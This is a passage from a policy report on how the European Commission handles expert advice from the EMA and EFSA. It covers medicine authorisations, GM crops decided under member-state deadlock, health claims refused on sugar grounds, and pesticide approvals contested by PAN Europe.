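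The additional evidence included three recent publications. One combined the results of three trials that the CHMP had already assessed, the second measured how much 12 clinicians agreed about the drug's use, and the third described a project to collect data on rare neuromuscular diseases. The CHMP found flaws in the methods of the combined analysis and concluded that this analysis could not outweigh the negative results of the individual trials. The other two publications contained no new data on whether the drug worked. The CHMP also considered reports from parents, doctors and patient organisations, but in June 2024 it again advised against renewal.

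Meanwhile, a judgment about another company's drug had led the EMA to convene a new group of neurology experts for Translarna and repeat that stage of the assessment. In March 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had ruled against the EMA over its assessment of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependency. According to *Deadly prices*, an investigation by the journalists' group Investigate Europe (Miñano, 2024), two of the experts advising on Hopveus worked for a competitor. The court also objected that the EMA had used an ad hoc expert group although it had a standing one for psychiatry.

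The company, PTC Therapeutics, then requested another re-examination, and in October 2024 the CHMP gave its fourth negative opinion. The Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025. PTC Therapeutics' *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025) told families that individual countries might still be able to provide the drug. A national exception for patients without alternatives does not change the CHMP's finding that the drug's effectiveness was unconfirmed, although the update presented this possibility as a sign of the drug's benefit.

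The CHMP's view prevailed, but Translarna was already on sale, and the Commission's return of the opinion and the delays kept it authorised for 14 months after the January 2024 opinion, much as a temporary renewal would have. Families who believed in the drug had access to it for longer, and health systems may have continued paying for a treatment that the CHMP considered unproven.

The second return concerned Aplidin, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The CHMP found in 2017 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks, and confirmed this after a re-examination in 2018. The Commission accordingly refused authorisation that year. PharmaMar, the Spanish company that developed the drug, went to court because one of the experts the EMA had consulted was involved in developing a rival product.

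On 28 June 2024, while the litigation continued, the European Commission revoked its refusal to authorise Aplidin. It sent the opinions back to the EMA and asked for a new assessment from the point at which the irregularity had occurred. The Commission cited the Hopveus judgment and wanted to remove any doubt about the experts' impartiality. Miñano described the decision as a rare rejection of the agency's advice, though the Commission had not concluded that Aplidin was safe or effective. The medicine remained unauthorised in the meantime.

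PharmaMar withdrew the application on 23 July 2025, during another re-examination, according to the EMA's *Aplidin*. The company said its marketing strategy had changed. The return therefore led to neither an authorisation nor a second refusal.

### Leqembi

Leqembi (lecanemab) is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, protein deposits that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In its main trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, it slowed their decline slightly. It also caused swelling and bleeding in the brain, which were serious in a minority of cases. In July 2024, the CHMP concluded that the benefit was too small to justify the risk.

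During the re-examination, the company, Eisai, proposed excluding people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who face the highest risk of these side effects. The EMA (2024) published the results for the remaining 1,521 participants.

| After 18 months, people with one or no copy of ApoE4 | Leqembi | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Average worsening on an 18-point dementia scale | 1.22 points | 1.75 points |
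| Swelling from fluid in the brain | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Small bleeds in the brain | 12.9% | 6.8% |

The benefit was about half a point, close to the result for the whole trial, and side effects were less common than among all treated patients. In November 2024, the CHMP recommended Leqembi for this group, with repeated brain scans and a controlled access programme. In July, the committee had reviewed largely the same data and reached the opposite conclusion for an overlapping group of patients. A government that still thought the benefit too small could cite that opinion.

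In January 2025, the Commission asked the CHMP whether safety information that had emerged since November required a change to the committee's opinion, and whether the instructions for reducing the risks were clear enough. The committee replied in February that its opinion did not need to change.

In a letter urging the Commission to approve Leqembi, Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patient associations, pointed out that the CHMP had adopted the November opinion by majority and reaffirmed it in February by consensus. The consensus does not necessarily mean that every member had come to support the drug, because in February members had to decide only whether the new information changed the opinion. A member who had opposed Leqembi in November could agree that the information did not change it.

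The governments remained divided, deadlocking in the Standing Committee on 21 March and in the Appeal Committee on 7 April. ADI's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025) quotes the Appeal Committee's minutes, which record that it voted separately on the two drafts and reached no opinion on either. The Commission was then free to adopt them. It authorised Leqembi on 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission authorises a drug for early treatment of Alzheimer's disease*.

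Patient groups complained of delay, and the decision on Leqembi came 152 days after the November opinion, more than twice the usual 67. However, the Commission's deadlines restart when the EMA answers a return, and the Commission decided 50 days after the CHMP reaffirmed its opinion. Leqembi therefore counts as a return, although this does not change how long patients whose disease was progressing had to wait.

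Deadlocked votes allowed the Commission to go ahead with its draft decisions on both Orphacol and Leqembi. The May 2012 draft refused Orphacol against the experts' advice, while the April 2025 draft authorised Leqembi, as the experts had recommended.

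## What happens when EFSA finds a genetically modified crop safe and governments cannot agree?

The Commission authorises the crop despite the deadlock if a company wants to import it as food or animal feed. It has tended to put off decisions on whether farmers can grow such crops in the EU, in one case for more than ten years.

### From application to decision

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA has been altered, usually by adding genes that let it survive a weedkiller or make a protein that kills insects. Under Regulation 1829/2003, an authorisation to sell a GM crop as food or feed in the EU lasts ten years and can be renewed.

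A company applies through a national authority, which passes the file to EFSA. The European Commission's *GMOs* shows in a flow chart that a national regulator also assesses the risks if the company wants farmers to grow the crop in the EU. EFSA consults the national regulators and publishes its opinion, and the public can comment on it. The Commission then has three months to send a draft decision to the Standing Committee. As with medicines, it must explain any difference between the draft and the opinion. If governments cannot reach a decision in the Standing Committee or then in the Appeal Committee, the Commission decides alone.

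The renewal of T25, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate, went through all these steps. The dates come from the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), and Parliament's vote count comes from HowTheyVote's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2024 | The chemical company BASF applies for renewal |
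| 8 August 2025 | EFSA publishes its opinion that T25 is as safe as conventional maize |
| 12 December 2025 | The Standing Committee deadlocks |
| 27 January 2026 | The Appeal Committee deadlocks |
| 11 February 2026 | Parliament objects by 462 votes to 169, with 22 abstentions |
| 10 March 2026 | The Commission renews the authorisation |

EFSA's opinion came more than 16 months after the application, and the remaining steps took another seven months. The governments deadlocked twice, even though, according to the Commission, EFSA had considered every question the national regulators raised and nobody had commented during the public consultation.

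### How often governments deadlock

Governments deadlocked on every GM crop up to the European Commission's 2015 review. Across EU policy as a whole, deadlock was already rare and becoming rarer. It occurred in about 4% of Standing Committee votes in 2012, about 2.7% in 2013 (53 of 1,959) and about 2.4% in 2014 (46 of 1,908).

In 2024, GM crops were still the exception to general agreement in the committees on health and food safety. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), these committees produced 1,066 majorities for a draft, none against, and ten deadlocks, all on GM crops. The Appeal Committee handled 11 cases from all policy fields, ten of them on GM crops, and deadlocked on every one. The Commission then adopted all ten GM decisions.

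The Commission authorised or renewed at least a dozen more GM products between April 2025 and June 2026. The first was a crop on which the Appeal Committee had deadlocked in October 2024, as the European Commission (2025) told Parliament. Another maize followed in September (Seed World, *EU Approves One GMO Maize for Food and Feed*, 2025), and four crops in December (European Commission, *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops*, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission authorised a sugar beet and renewed a maize (ISAAA, *European Commission Authorizes GM Sugar Beet and Renews GM Maize*, 2026). T25 followed in March, and three more crops on 29 June (ZHAW, *Commission authorises and renews use of three safe genetically modified crops*, 2026).

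One of the June renewals, for the maize NK603 × T25, followed deadlocks in both committees that April and June, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026). Governments deadlocked twice more over the soybean MON 87769, in September and October 2026.

No GM food or feed appears to have been refused authorisation after a favourable EFSA opinion. The Commission wrote in 2015 that it had not been able to justify an EU-wide ban on products EFSA considered safe. Parliament, which would have welcomed a refusal, complained in July 2026 that the Commission "continues to authorise GMOs".

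The Commission found in 2015 that in votes on genetically modified food and feed, more governments typically supported a draft decision than opposed it, though never enough for a qualified majority. It also found that opponents' objections most often reflected national concerns beyond safety rather than scientific disagreement. Better evidence from EFSA would therefore probably not change many votes.

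### Imports and cultivation

Livestock farmers depend on GM imports. In 2013 the EU imported over 60% of the plant protein it needed, mostly as soya, and 90% of those imports came from countries where GM varieties covered about 90% of soybean fields. According to industry figures in the 2015 review, non-GM soya cost about €40 more per tonne under long-term contracts and up to €100 more on the spot market. Shoppers see little sign of these imports, because few GM foods are on sale and the law does not require labels on meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed.

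This gives even governments that do not want to stop imports a reason to avoid supporting them openly. A minister who abstains can tell voters that the government did not approve the crop, while farmers still get their feed because the Commission authorises it. In *OGM*, an article for the French campaign site Inf'OGM, Krinke (2017) says governments often blame the EU for decisions they do not want to defend at home. The voting record fits this explanation, although it cannot show why any particular government abstained.

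Cultivation meets more direct opposition. The 2015 review gives the results of the main votes.

| Crop for cultivation | Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MON810 maize | 1998 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Amflora potato | 2007 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 1507 and Bt11 maize | 2009 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 1507 maize | 2014 | 5 | 19 | 4 |

Only the 1998 vote produced a qualified majority, and it came before the 2003 law. By 2015, MON810 was the only GM crop that farmers in the EU could legally grow. In 2013 they grew it on 1.5% of the EU's maize land, almost all of it in Spain. Nine governments had used emergency clauses to keep it out.

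Importing a GM crop and growing one also carry different risks. Imported grain mostly goes to mills and feedlots, whereas a growing plant can affect local insects and spread its pollen. Refusing cultivation costs farmers less than refusing imports, since they can plant conventional maize instead. A government can therefore consistently accept GM feed imports while opposing GM cultivation.

### Maize 1507

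Maize 1507, which its developer Pioneer-DuPont sold as Herculex, makes the protein Cry1F, which kills the caterpillars of certain moths, including the European corn borer. It also tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. The company applied in 2001 for permission to market and grow it in the EU.

*The EU Adventures of 'Herculex'* (Weimer and Pisani, 2014) recounts that EFSA issued six opinions on the maize between 2005 and 2012. In 2005 EFSA concluded that growing the maize would not harm health or the environment. Several governments were not satisfied, so the Commission asked EFSA for more precise safeguards and told it to contact French scientists who disagreed about how to monitor the effects on other insects. EFSA replied that evaluating the company's monitoring plan as a whole was outside its remit. In 2008 the Commission sent EFSA 11 independent studies, and EFSA found nothing new in them.

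In 2010 the Commission went back to EFSA with a critique by the German institute Testbiotech, which argued that 1507's pollen contained a high concentration of the toxin. This time EFSA acknowledged that its methods needed improving. In 2011 it estimated that the concentration of Cry1F in the pollen was about 350 times that of the corresponding protein in MON810. It also identified risks to sensitive butterflies and a risk that pests would evolve resistance. EFSA still concluded that the maize was unlikely to raise environmental concerns if growers took measures to control these risks.

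Repeatedly returning the case to EFSA therefore changed the content of its advice but not its conclusion. Weimer and Pisani argue that pressure from national authorities, independent scientists and the Commission made EFSA take uncertainty more seriously. They also criticise the Commission for making little use of EFSA's later opinions. In its 2013 proposal to authorise the maize, the Commission cited "no evidence" of likely harm and left out most of the risks that EFSA had identified in those opinions.

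Pioneer went to court twice to get a decision. It first sued in 2007, and the Commission then put a draft authorisation to the Standing Committee, which deadlocked in 2009. The rules at the time required the Commission to send a proposal to the Council next, but it did not. Pioneer sued again, and on 26 September 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The judgment required the Commission to send the proposal to the Council but did not require it to authorise the maize.

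The Commission sent its proposal to the Council that November, 12 years after the application. In January 2014 Parliament called on the Council to reject it, which Weimer and Pisani describe as Parliament's first active intervention in such a procedure. In February, 19 governments opposed the proposal, five supported it and four abstained. The Council still weighted votes by country, and the opponents' votes did not add up to a qualified majority.

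The vote was informal and meant to show where governments stood. Twelve ministers then asked the health commissioner, Tonio Borg, to withdraw the proposal. The old rules required the Commission to adopt its proposal if the Council could not agree, but the Commission did not adopt it. Governments deadlocked again in 2017, in both the Standing Committee and the Appeal Committee, and no authorisation followed. MON810 is still the only GM crop that farmers in the EU may grow.

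The Commission sent the maize 1507 file back to EFSA several times but never rejected its conclusion, so this is a case of delay rather than departure from EFSA's advice. For the company, the effect was much the same as a refusal.

### Must the Commission authorise?

The 2011 voting rules let the Commission choose whether to adopt a draft decision when governments are deadlocked, but it argued in its 2015 review that it has little choice in practice over GM crops. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires it to decide within a reasonable time. The Court of Justice has also held, in *Canal Satélite Digital*, that a prior authorisation system is lawful only if it is not so long, costly or vague that it deters companies from pursuing their plans.

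The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that this moratorium had caused undue delay. The General Court's 2013 judgment on maize 1507 also supports the Commission's view that it has a legal duty to decide on applications. However, the Commission left the maize 1507 application undecided for years after the judgment, so this duty cannot fully explain why it authorises imports so reliably.

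Although the Commission must make a decision, Article 7 of the 2003 regulation lets it consider other legitimate factors as well as EFSA's opinion. In 2015 the Commission said it could defend a refusal based on those factors only if an overriding public interest justified it, of the kind that allows a government to restrict trade between member states. Public morality is one such interest, but under EU case law a purely economic aim, such as protecting farmers from competition, is not. The Commission said it had never found a ground strong enough for an EU-wide ban.

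Critics argue that the Commission has not tried hard enough. Parliament's July 2026 resolution lists several grounds for refusal that are outside EFSA's remit. Farmers who grow herbicide-tolerant crops may use more weedkiller as weeds become resistant, which damages soil, water and wildlife in the exporting countries. In 2022 the EU and other governments agreed on a global target to cut the risk from pesticides by at least half by 2030. European farmers also have to compete with crops grown using a weedkiller that they are not allowed to use.

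The critics' best example is the herbicide glufosinate, which is classified as toxic to reproduction and whose EU approval expired in 2018. In its reply on T25, the European Commission noted that the approval lapsed because the manufacturer withdrew its application for renewal. It added that authorising a GM crop is legally separate from authorising a herbicide, and that limits on residues protect consumers whether their food is imported or produced in the EU.

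The Commission has nevertheless begun to address the problem through other laws. In November 2025 it launched a study on how to keep the most hazardous banned pesticides from returning to the EU in imports. It has also proposed letting regulators cut the permitted residues of certain pesticides in imported food to the lowest measurable level. These limits would also cover conventional crops, whereas refusing T25 would not affect the use of glufosinate on other maize. The proposal is probably the better remedy for residues, but it would not help wildlife in an exporting country if the chemical left little trace in the grain.

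The Commission's claim that it cannot refuse is therefore plausible, but no court has had to rule on it because the Commission has not refused a GM food on these grounds. A refusal based on the specific harm of one herbicide would be easier to defend than one based on general public opposition to GM food.

### Parliament's objections

Parliament adopted 36 objections to GM authorisations in its 2014–2019 term and 38 in the next. It had adopted another 31 by 21 October 2026, according to *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*, a page on the vote-tracking website Votemap. That day's objection passed by 442 to 196. In the current term, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have voted against every objection, while the Socialists, the Greens, the Left and the groups furthest to the right have mostly voted in favour.

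Parliament's objections do not bind the Commission and often come too late to influence it. When Parliament objected to eight GM products in November 2024, the Commission had already adopted seven of the decisions. Parliament's right of scrutiny covers only whether the Commission has exceeded its powers, so the Commission maintains that it has no duty to answer criticism of a crop's safety or environmental effects. It usually answers anyway, mostly by referring to EFSA's assessment.

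Some of Parliament's criticism concerns the science. In its July 2026 resolution, Parliament objects that EFSA did not require long-term toxicity studies or examine in detail how residues of several pesticides might act together. In its reply on T25, the Commission says that EFSA, within its responsibilities, covered all relevant aspects of safety, including possible combined effects of herbicides. Parliament's resolution also notes that EFSA's GM panel does not assess herbicide residues, which the EU regulates under its pesticide laws. This separation becomes a problem if a genetic modification changes how a plant breaks down a herbicide, and the plant experts and the chemical experts each leave the question to the other group.

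Parliament also wants the Commission to stop authorising GM crops without a qualified majority of governments. Abstentions now help the Commission because they leave it free to adopt its draft. Parliament's rule would make them help opponents instead, so a crop could be refused authorisation even if more governments supported it than opposed it. Inf'OGM complains that the Commission can take a draft to the Appeal Committee after governments reject it, which gives the Commission more chances to win than to lose.

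### Attempts to end the deadlock

Since 2015, Directive 2015/412 has let a member state ban or restrict the cultivation of an EU-authorised GM crop on its own territory without blocking it elsewhere. The government must have compelling reasons, such as land-use planning or the effects on local farming, that are separate from the health and environmental risks EFSA assesses. EFSA's finding that the crop is safe still applies throughout the EU.

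By October 2015, 17 governments had asked to keep GM maize off their entire territory. This opt-out meant they could let other countries grow maize 1507 without having it grown at home, but it did not make opponents willing to support an authorisation, and the 2017 votes still ended in deadlock.

The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed in April 2015. Governments could not have cited the risks EFSA had assessed, and any ban would still have had to comply with the rules on free movement of goods. They would therefore have needed much the same kind of public-interest ground that the Commission said it could not find for an EU-wide ban. The proposal never became law. Parliament rejected it in October 2015 by 577 votes to 75, partly because members feared that national bans would be unworkable in a market without border checks.

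In 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the Appeal Committee and making governments' votes public. Under those rules, a vote of 19 against and five in favour, as on maize 1507, could have become a clear rejection, while proposals to allow imports might have won clear majorities. Parliament and the Council never adopted the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in July 2025. Parliament has kept asking for a new one.

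### Gene-edited plants

The EU has since removed some plants from the procedure. On 17 June 2026, Parliament adopted rules on plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from an unrelated species. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the rules as a way to give farmers hardier, higher-yielding plants.

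The rules divide gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. These plants are exempt from GM law, so authorities only check that they meet the criteria, without requiring a full risk assessment or a marketing authorisation. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which stay under GM law with some easier requirements.

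Rapporteurs in France's Assemblée nationale objected that the rules, then still a proposal, would let developers avoid a risk analysis. A speaker there argued that the line between the categories had no agreed scientific basis, citing the French food safety agency ANSES. EFSA examined ANSES's criticism in 2024 and concluded that treating category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones was scientifically justified.

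Governments will no longer vote on whether each category 1 plant may enter the market, so they cannot deadlock over it. Lawmakers settled the question in advance by setting the criteria for category 1. Most current disputes will continue, however, because herbicide-tolerant plants cannot qualify for category 1 and crops with inserted foreign genes, such as T25, remain under the 2003 regulation.

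## When do decisions on health claims, pesticides and additives depart from EFSA's advice?

The Commission has refused at least eight health claims that EFSA found scientifically sound, because they would have encouraged people to eat more sugar, fat or salt. By contrast, it has approved substances for use in pesticides despite serious concerns raised by EFSA. It followed EFSA's advice on the additive titanium dioxide and banned it from food. EFSA answers a different question under each set of rules, so a departure from its advice means something different in each case.

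### What EFSA checks in a health claim

A health claim is a statement on a label or in an advertisement that links a food to health, such as "calcium is needed for the maintenance of normal bones". Regulation 1924/2006 prohibits these claims unless the Commission has put them on a list of permitted claims. Any company can use a listed claim if its product meets the conditions.

EFSA has five months to assess a health claim application. It checks whether the evidence shows that the food causes the claimed effect, and whether the wording meets certain criteria. It does not consider whether people should eat more of the food, but the Commission can, as another legitimate factor. The 2006 regulation also forbids ambiguous or misleading claims, so the Commission can refuse a claim on that ground whatever EFSA finds.

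For the first list of health claims, governments submitted more than 44,000 claims in 2008, which the Commission condensed into 4,637. EFSA announced in 2011 that it had found enough evidence for about one in five of those it reviewed. The Commission permitted 222 claims in May 2012, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Food labelling in the EU* (2024).

The Commission also refused two claims that EFSA had found substantiated. One stated that fats help the body absorb certain vitamins, the other that sodium helps maintain normal muscle function. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (European Commission, 2012), which contains the list, gives as the reason that the claims would encourage people to consume nutrients that health authorities advise them to cut back on.

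### The glucose claims

Dextro Energy, a German company, sells tablets that consist almost entirely of glucose, a simple sugar. In 2011 the company applied to use five health claims about the role of glucose in energy metabolism, physical activity and muscle function. Two were for the general public and three for active people used to endurance training.

The Commission received EFSA's favourable opinions on 11 May 2012. In one, EFSA had established that glucose contributes to the body's normal release of energy, and its opinions on the other four claims referred back to that finding.

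Five days later, the Commission adopted the 2012 list and refused the claims about fats and sodium. It could have used the same argument against the glucose claims then, but took almost 32 months to do so. NutraIngredients' *Dextro Energy glucose claims contest goes into extra time at ECJ* (2016) attributes the glucose refusal to objections from member states, after three years of debate. Some officials were still unsure about the law in 2014. At a meeting on another claim that year, participants asked what legal basis there was for refusing a claim with a favourable EFSA opinion, according to a bulletin from the UK's Department of Health (2014).

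The Commission refused all five glucose claims on 6 January 2015, with the agreement of the governments in the Standing Committee. It accepted EFSA's finding but objected, in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/8* (2015), that the claims would encourage people to eat sugar while health authorities were telling them to eat less. The Commission concluded that this would send consumers "a conflicting and confusing message", which broke the rule against ambiguous or misleading claims, and that warnings or restrictions on use would not remove the confusion.

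The last point mattered because the Commission had authorised other claims about carbohydrates with restrictions. Luca Bucchini, a consultant quoted in NutraIngredients' *Glucose health claims*, said a sports claim had raised the same concerns but passed because the Commission could limit its use. Only foods for adults who have done very intense or prolonged exercise may carry the claim that carbohydrates help muscles recover. A claim about carbohydrates and brain function may appear only on foods low in sugars or without added sugars.

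A sugar limit would not have helped Dextro, whose tablets are nearly all sugar. Restricting the claims to a specific audience might have helped, since three of them already targeted people who train for endurance. The Commission's treatment of sugars was also uneven. Katharine Jenner of the campaign group Action on Sugar welcomed the refusal but told NutraIngredients it surprised her, because a claim about fructose had succeeded.

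Dextro asked the General Court to annul the refusal, arguing that the Commission had disregarded EFSA's assessment and could have required a warning or a maximum dose instead. The court dismissed the case on 16 March 2016. It held that the regulation lets the Commission decide how much weight to give EFSA's opinion, other EU law and other legitimate factors, as Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission Is Not Bound by EFSA's Approval* (2016) explains. A scientifically correct claim could still mislead if it mentioned only the benefits of glucose and left out the risks of eating more sugar. The court thought a label promoting the benefits of sugar while warning against it would be contradictory.

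Dextro appealed, relying on a passage in the regulation's preamble that makes scientific substantiation the main consideration. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 8 June 2017 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms that a number of health claims relating to glucose*, 2017). According to *Health Claims*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the Court found that the Commission had based the refusal on legitimate factors and had not acted disproportionately or treated Dextro unequally.

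The refusal departed from EFSA's advice, but the Commission and EFSA did not disagree about the science. The Commission relied on separate scientific advice about how much sugar people should eat, a question EFSA's assessment did not cover.

Nutrient profiles might have prevented the dispute. These are limits on nutrients such as sugar, salt and fat, above which a food may not carry health claims. With them, companies would know before applying whether their products could qualify. The 2006 regulation required the Commission to set the profiles by January 2009, but it had still not done so in September 2024, according to the European Court of Auditors. Dextro raised the lack of profiles in its appeal, but the Court of Justice did not consider the argument because the company had not made it in the lower court.

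The glucose case became a precedent. In 2021 EFSA assessed a claim about isomaltulose, a sugar made of glucose and fructose. The applicant, BENEO, wanted to advertise that isomaltulose provides energy and that the body breaks it down more slowly than other sugars. EFSA replied that the speed of breakdown did not affect the sugar's contribution to energy metabolism, and BENEO agreed to drop that part. EFSA found the remaining claim substantiated but could not set a minimum amount, because any quantity of any carbohydrate, protein or fat provides energy.

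The Commission refused the isomaltulose claim in July 2024, almost three years after EFSA's opinion. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2105* (2024) repeats the reasoning about sugar and cites the glucose refusal. By then the claim gave shoppers almost no information specific to isomaltulose, so they lost little of use when it was refused.

### How many sound claims the Commission has refused or left pending

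These refusals add up to eight: one for fats, one for sodium, five for glucose and one for isomaltulose. There may be others. The five glucose claims rest on a single scientific finding, so the eight refusals amount to four departures if counted by finding.

All eight refusals were stricter than EFSA's assessment. There is little basis in law for authorising a claim that EFSA found unsubstantiated, because health claims must rest on generally accepted scientific evidence. In 2012 the Commission held that it should not authorise such claims.

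The European Commission left other claims with favourable opinions pending. It wrote in 2012 that it could not yet decide on some claims EFSA had evaluated, because of "other legitimate factors", but did not say how many. The Commission later confirmed, when it dealt with the claim about carbohydrates and brain function, that this claim had been one of them.

Five claims about caffeine were delayed much longer. EFSA had supported them in 2011, but governments worried about how much caffeine people consumed, particularly in energy drinks. In 2015 EFSA concluded that up to 400 milligrams a day, and 200 milligrams at one time, was safe for adults in general. The Standing Committee then backed four of the claims, on endurance, alertness and concentration, according to BeverageDaily's *EU committee vote backs 4 caffeine claims* (2016). It did not back the fifth, that caffeine makes exercise feel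 less strenuous.

Parliament objected to the draft in July 2016, which blocked the authorisation because health claims fell under the older procedure that gives Parliament a veto. The draft already barred the alertness and concentration claims from foods aimed at children and adolescents. However, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the draft Commission regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2016), 68% of adolescents regularly consume energy drinks, and a quarter of those drink three or more cans in a session. At up to 80 milligrams of caffeine a can, three cans can contain 240 milligrams, which is more than EFSA's single-dose limit for adults. The proposed label would have given only a daily maximum.

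Companies may keep using health claims from the original national lists until the Commission decides on them, whereas they cannot sell GM crops while they wait for a decision. By leaving the caffeine claims undecided, the Commission therefore allowed advertising that Parliament had voted against.

The largest group of pending claims concerns plant substances, or botanicals. The Commission halted EFSA's assessment of these claims because there were no human studies to show whether the substances worked. In 2024 there were still 2,078 claims on hold, and the European Court of Auditors warned that they exposed consumers to statements without scientific support. EFSA has not given an opinion on them, so they do not count as departures from its advice or as delays after an opinion.

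### What EFSA's conclusions on pesticides mean

Under Regulation 1107/2009, the Commission approves the active substances in pesticides (the ingredients that act against pests) for the whole EU. National authorities then authorise the products that contain them. To get a substance approved, a company applies to one member state, whose regulator drafts an assessment. EFSA reviews the draft with the other national regulators and sends its conclusion to the Commission.

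The company must name one or more representative uses, such as spraying a certain product on wheat at a given dose. The Commission can approve the substance only if at least one of these uses meets the safety criteria. EFSA assesses the uses and lists any missing data and concerns, but does not recommend approval or refusal.

EFSA's most serious finding is a "critical area of concern". It uses this label when it has enough information to assess a substance's representative uses and expects every one of them to harm health or groundwater or have an unacceptable effect on the environment. In that case EFSA does not expect the substance to meet the approval criteria, according to the *Decision in joint cases 1570/2018/JF-JN and 1973/2018/JF-JN* by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

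The Commission reads this as a conclusion about the uses in the application, not as a recommendation to refuse approval. A substance that EFSA expects to harm birds when farmers spray it on open fields might still be safe in a closed greenhouse, a use the company did not include in its application. The Commission says it approves a substance if it considers at least one use safe in at least one member state. National authorities can then examine particular products and local conditions.

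Whether such an approval departs from EFSA's advice therefore depends on how one reads EFSA's conclusion. The campaign group PAN Europe (Pesticide Action Network Europe) thinks it does, because EFSA has found no safe use in the evidence. The Commission's view is that EFSA has assessed only some of the possible uses, so approving the substance for others does not contradict EFSA's conclusion.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

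PAN Europe complained in 2018 to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who inspected the files on five approved pesticide substances. EFSA had identified critical areas of concern for picolinafen and benzovindiflupyr, and no safe use for flazasulfuron and isofetamid. It had reported both problems for epoxiconazole. O'Reilly chose the five from a list that PAN Europe supplied, so they cannot show how often substances are approved despite such findings.

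O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, concluded in November 2020 that EFSA had lacked the necessary data and so had not assessed the uses for which the Commission approved the five substances. She did not judge whether the substances were safe. In her preliminary findings, she had written that the Commission "took it upon itself to fill the gaps". The Commission had not asked EFSA for clarification on flazasulfuron, isofetamid or epoxiconazole, and its published reports did not explain clearly why it had approved the five substances despite EFSA's conclusions.

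The Commission replied that it had not needed clarification, because EFSA's conclusions and the accompanying documents were clear enough. The Commission and the member states had agreed that the concerns did not apply to every use. The Commission said it refuses approval if EFSA's conclusions allow no safe use in any member state. It conceded that two of its reports were hard for non-experts to understand.

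EFSA partly supported the Commission's reading. Until October 2018, its summary tables marked in grey the uses it could not identify as safe. It stopped doing this because readers could conclude that those uses were unsafe, even though restrictions the company had not proposed might have made them safe.

The Commission is right that a lack of proof of safety does not prove danger, but the law requires evidence of a safe use, not just the possibility of one. The Commission could have sent the file back to EFSA to check whether a safe use exists, just as it returns files on medicines to the medicines agency. O'Reilly made non-binding suggestions that the Commission approve substances only for uses that EFSA has confirmed to be safe, consult EFSA about any others and explain its approvals in plain language.

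In a 2018 meeting with EFSA, the Commission's health department said that outside scrutiny had reduced its "flexibility" when proposing decisions and that it could leave fewer issues to the member states, according to meeting notes quoted in PAN Europe's *Comment to the Ombudsman* (2020). The quoted passages suggest that the Commission had been passing unresolved safety questions to national authorities. PAN Europe takes them as an indirect admission that the Commission had broken the law for years, but they do not go that far.

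### Counting pesticide approvals

There appears to be no independent count of substances that the Commission approved despite critical areas of concern. PAN Europe claims there are hundreds of cases. It lists at least 80 approvals despite high risks to birds, 70 to mammals, 60 to aquatic life, 20 to bees, 20 to other arthropods and 10 to earthworms.

These figures add up to 260, but some substances may be counted more than once because one substance can endanger several kinds of animal. The list could cover as few as 80 approvals if every substance on it is among the 80 listed for birds. PAN Europe also calls every case illegal, which assumes that its reading of EFSA's conclusions is correct.

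Another possible measure is how often the Commission approves a substance while asking the company for more data later. This procedure is meant for confirmatory data that increase confidence in a decision. PAN Europe used the Commission's figures to calculate how many approval decisions followed this procedure.

| Year | Approval decisions that requested confirmatory data |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% |
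| 2016 | 60% |
| 2017 | 38% |
| 2018 | 50% |
| 2019 | 55% |

This does not measure the rate of departures either, because the missing data may concern a minor point, such as the exact composition of a substance. Some gaps were more serious. In 80 of 112 cases, EFSA was not satisfied with companies' data on what happens to pesticide residues when waterworks treat drinking water. The Commission said companies could not supply adequate data until EFSA issued guidance, while EFSA said the companies could have used published research.

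Confirmatory data have sometimes shown that an approval was too permissive. In two of ten cases the Ombudsman examined in an earlier inquiry, the Commission used the new data to tighten the conditions or propose tighter ones. It limited how much haloxyfop-P farmers could apply and how often, to protect groundwater. It proposed restricting malathion to greenhouses because the data did not show that the risks to birds were acceptable. Farmers may therefore have used both substances for years under conditions that did not protect the environment well enough.

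A contested approval can still follow EFSA's advice. In November 2023, the Commission renewed the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate for ten years. EFSA had found no critical areas of concern, but the votes in both committees had produced no opinion.

Some disputes now concern endocrine disruptors, which are substances that disrupt hormones. PAN Europe's *EU continues extending permits for some of the most toxic pesticides* reports that three substances EFSA had identified as endocrine disruptors were still under consideration for renewal, and that governments wanted exemptions from the safety criteria. The Commission could accept EFSA's finding in full and still renew a substance's approval under a lawful exemption.

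Pesticide approvals currently expire, and EFSA reviews the evidence again when a company applies for renewal. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed unlimited approvals for certain pesticides, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs deplore that European Commission is still leaving door open*. A leaked draft would have allowed them for up to 90% of approved substances, but the Commission scaled this back. Fewer renewals would give EFSA more time for other work but fewer regular occasions to raise concerns about substances already in use.

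### Titanium dioxide

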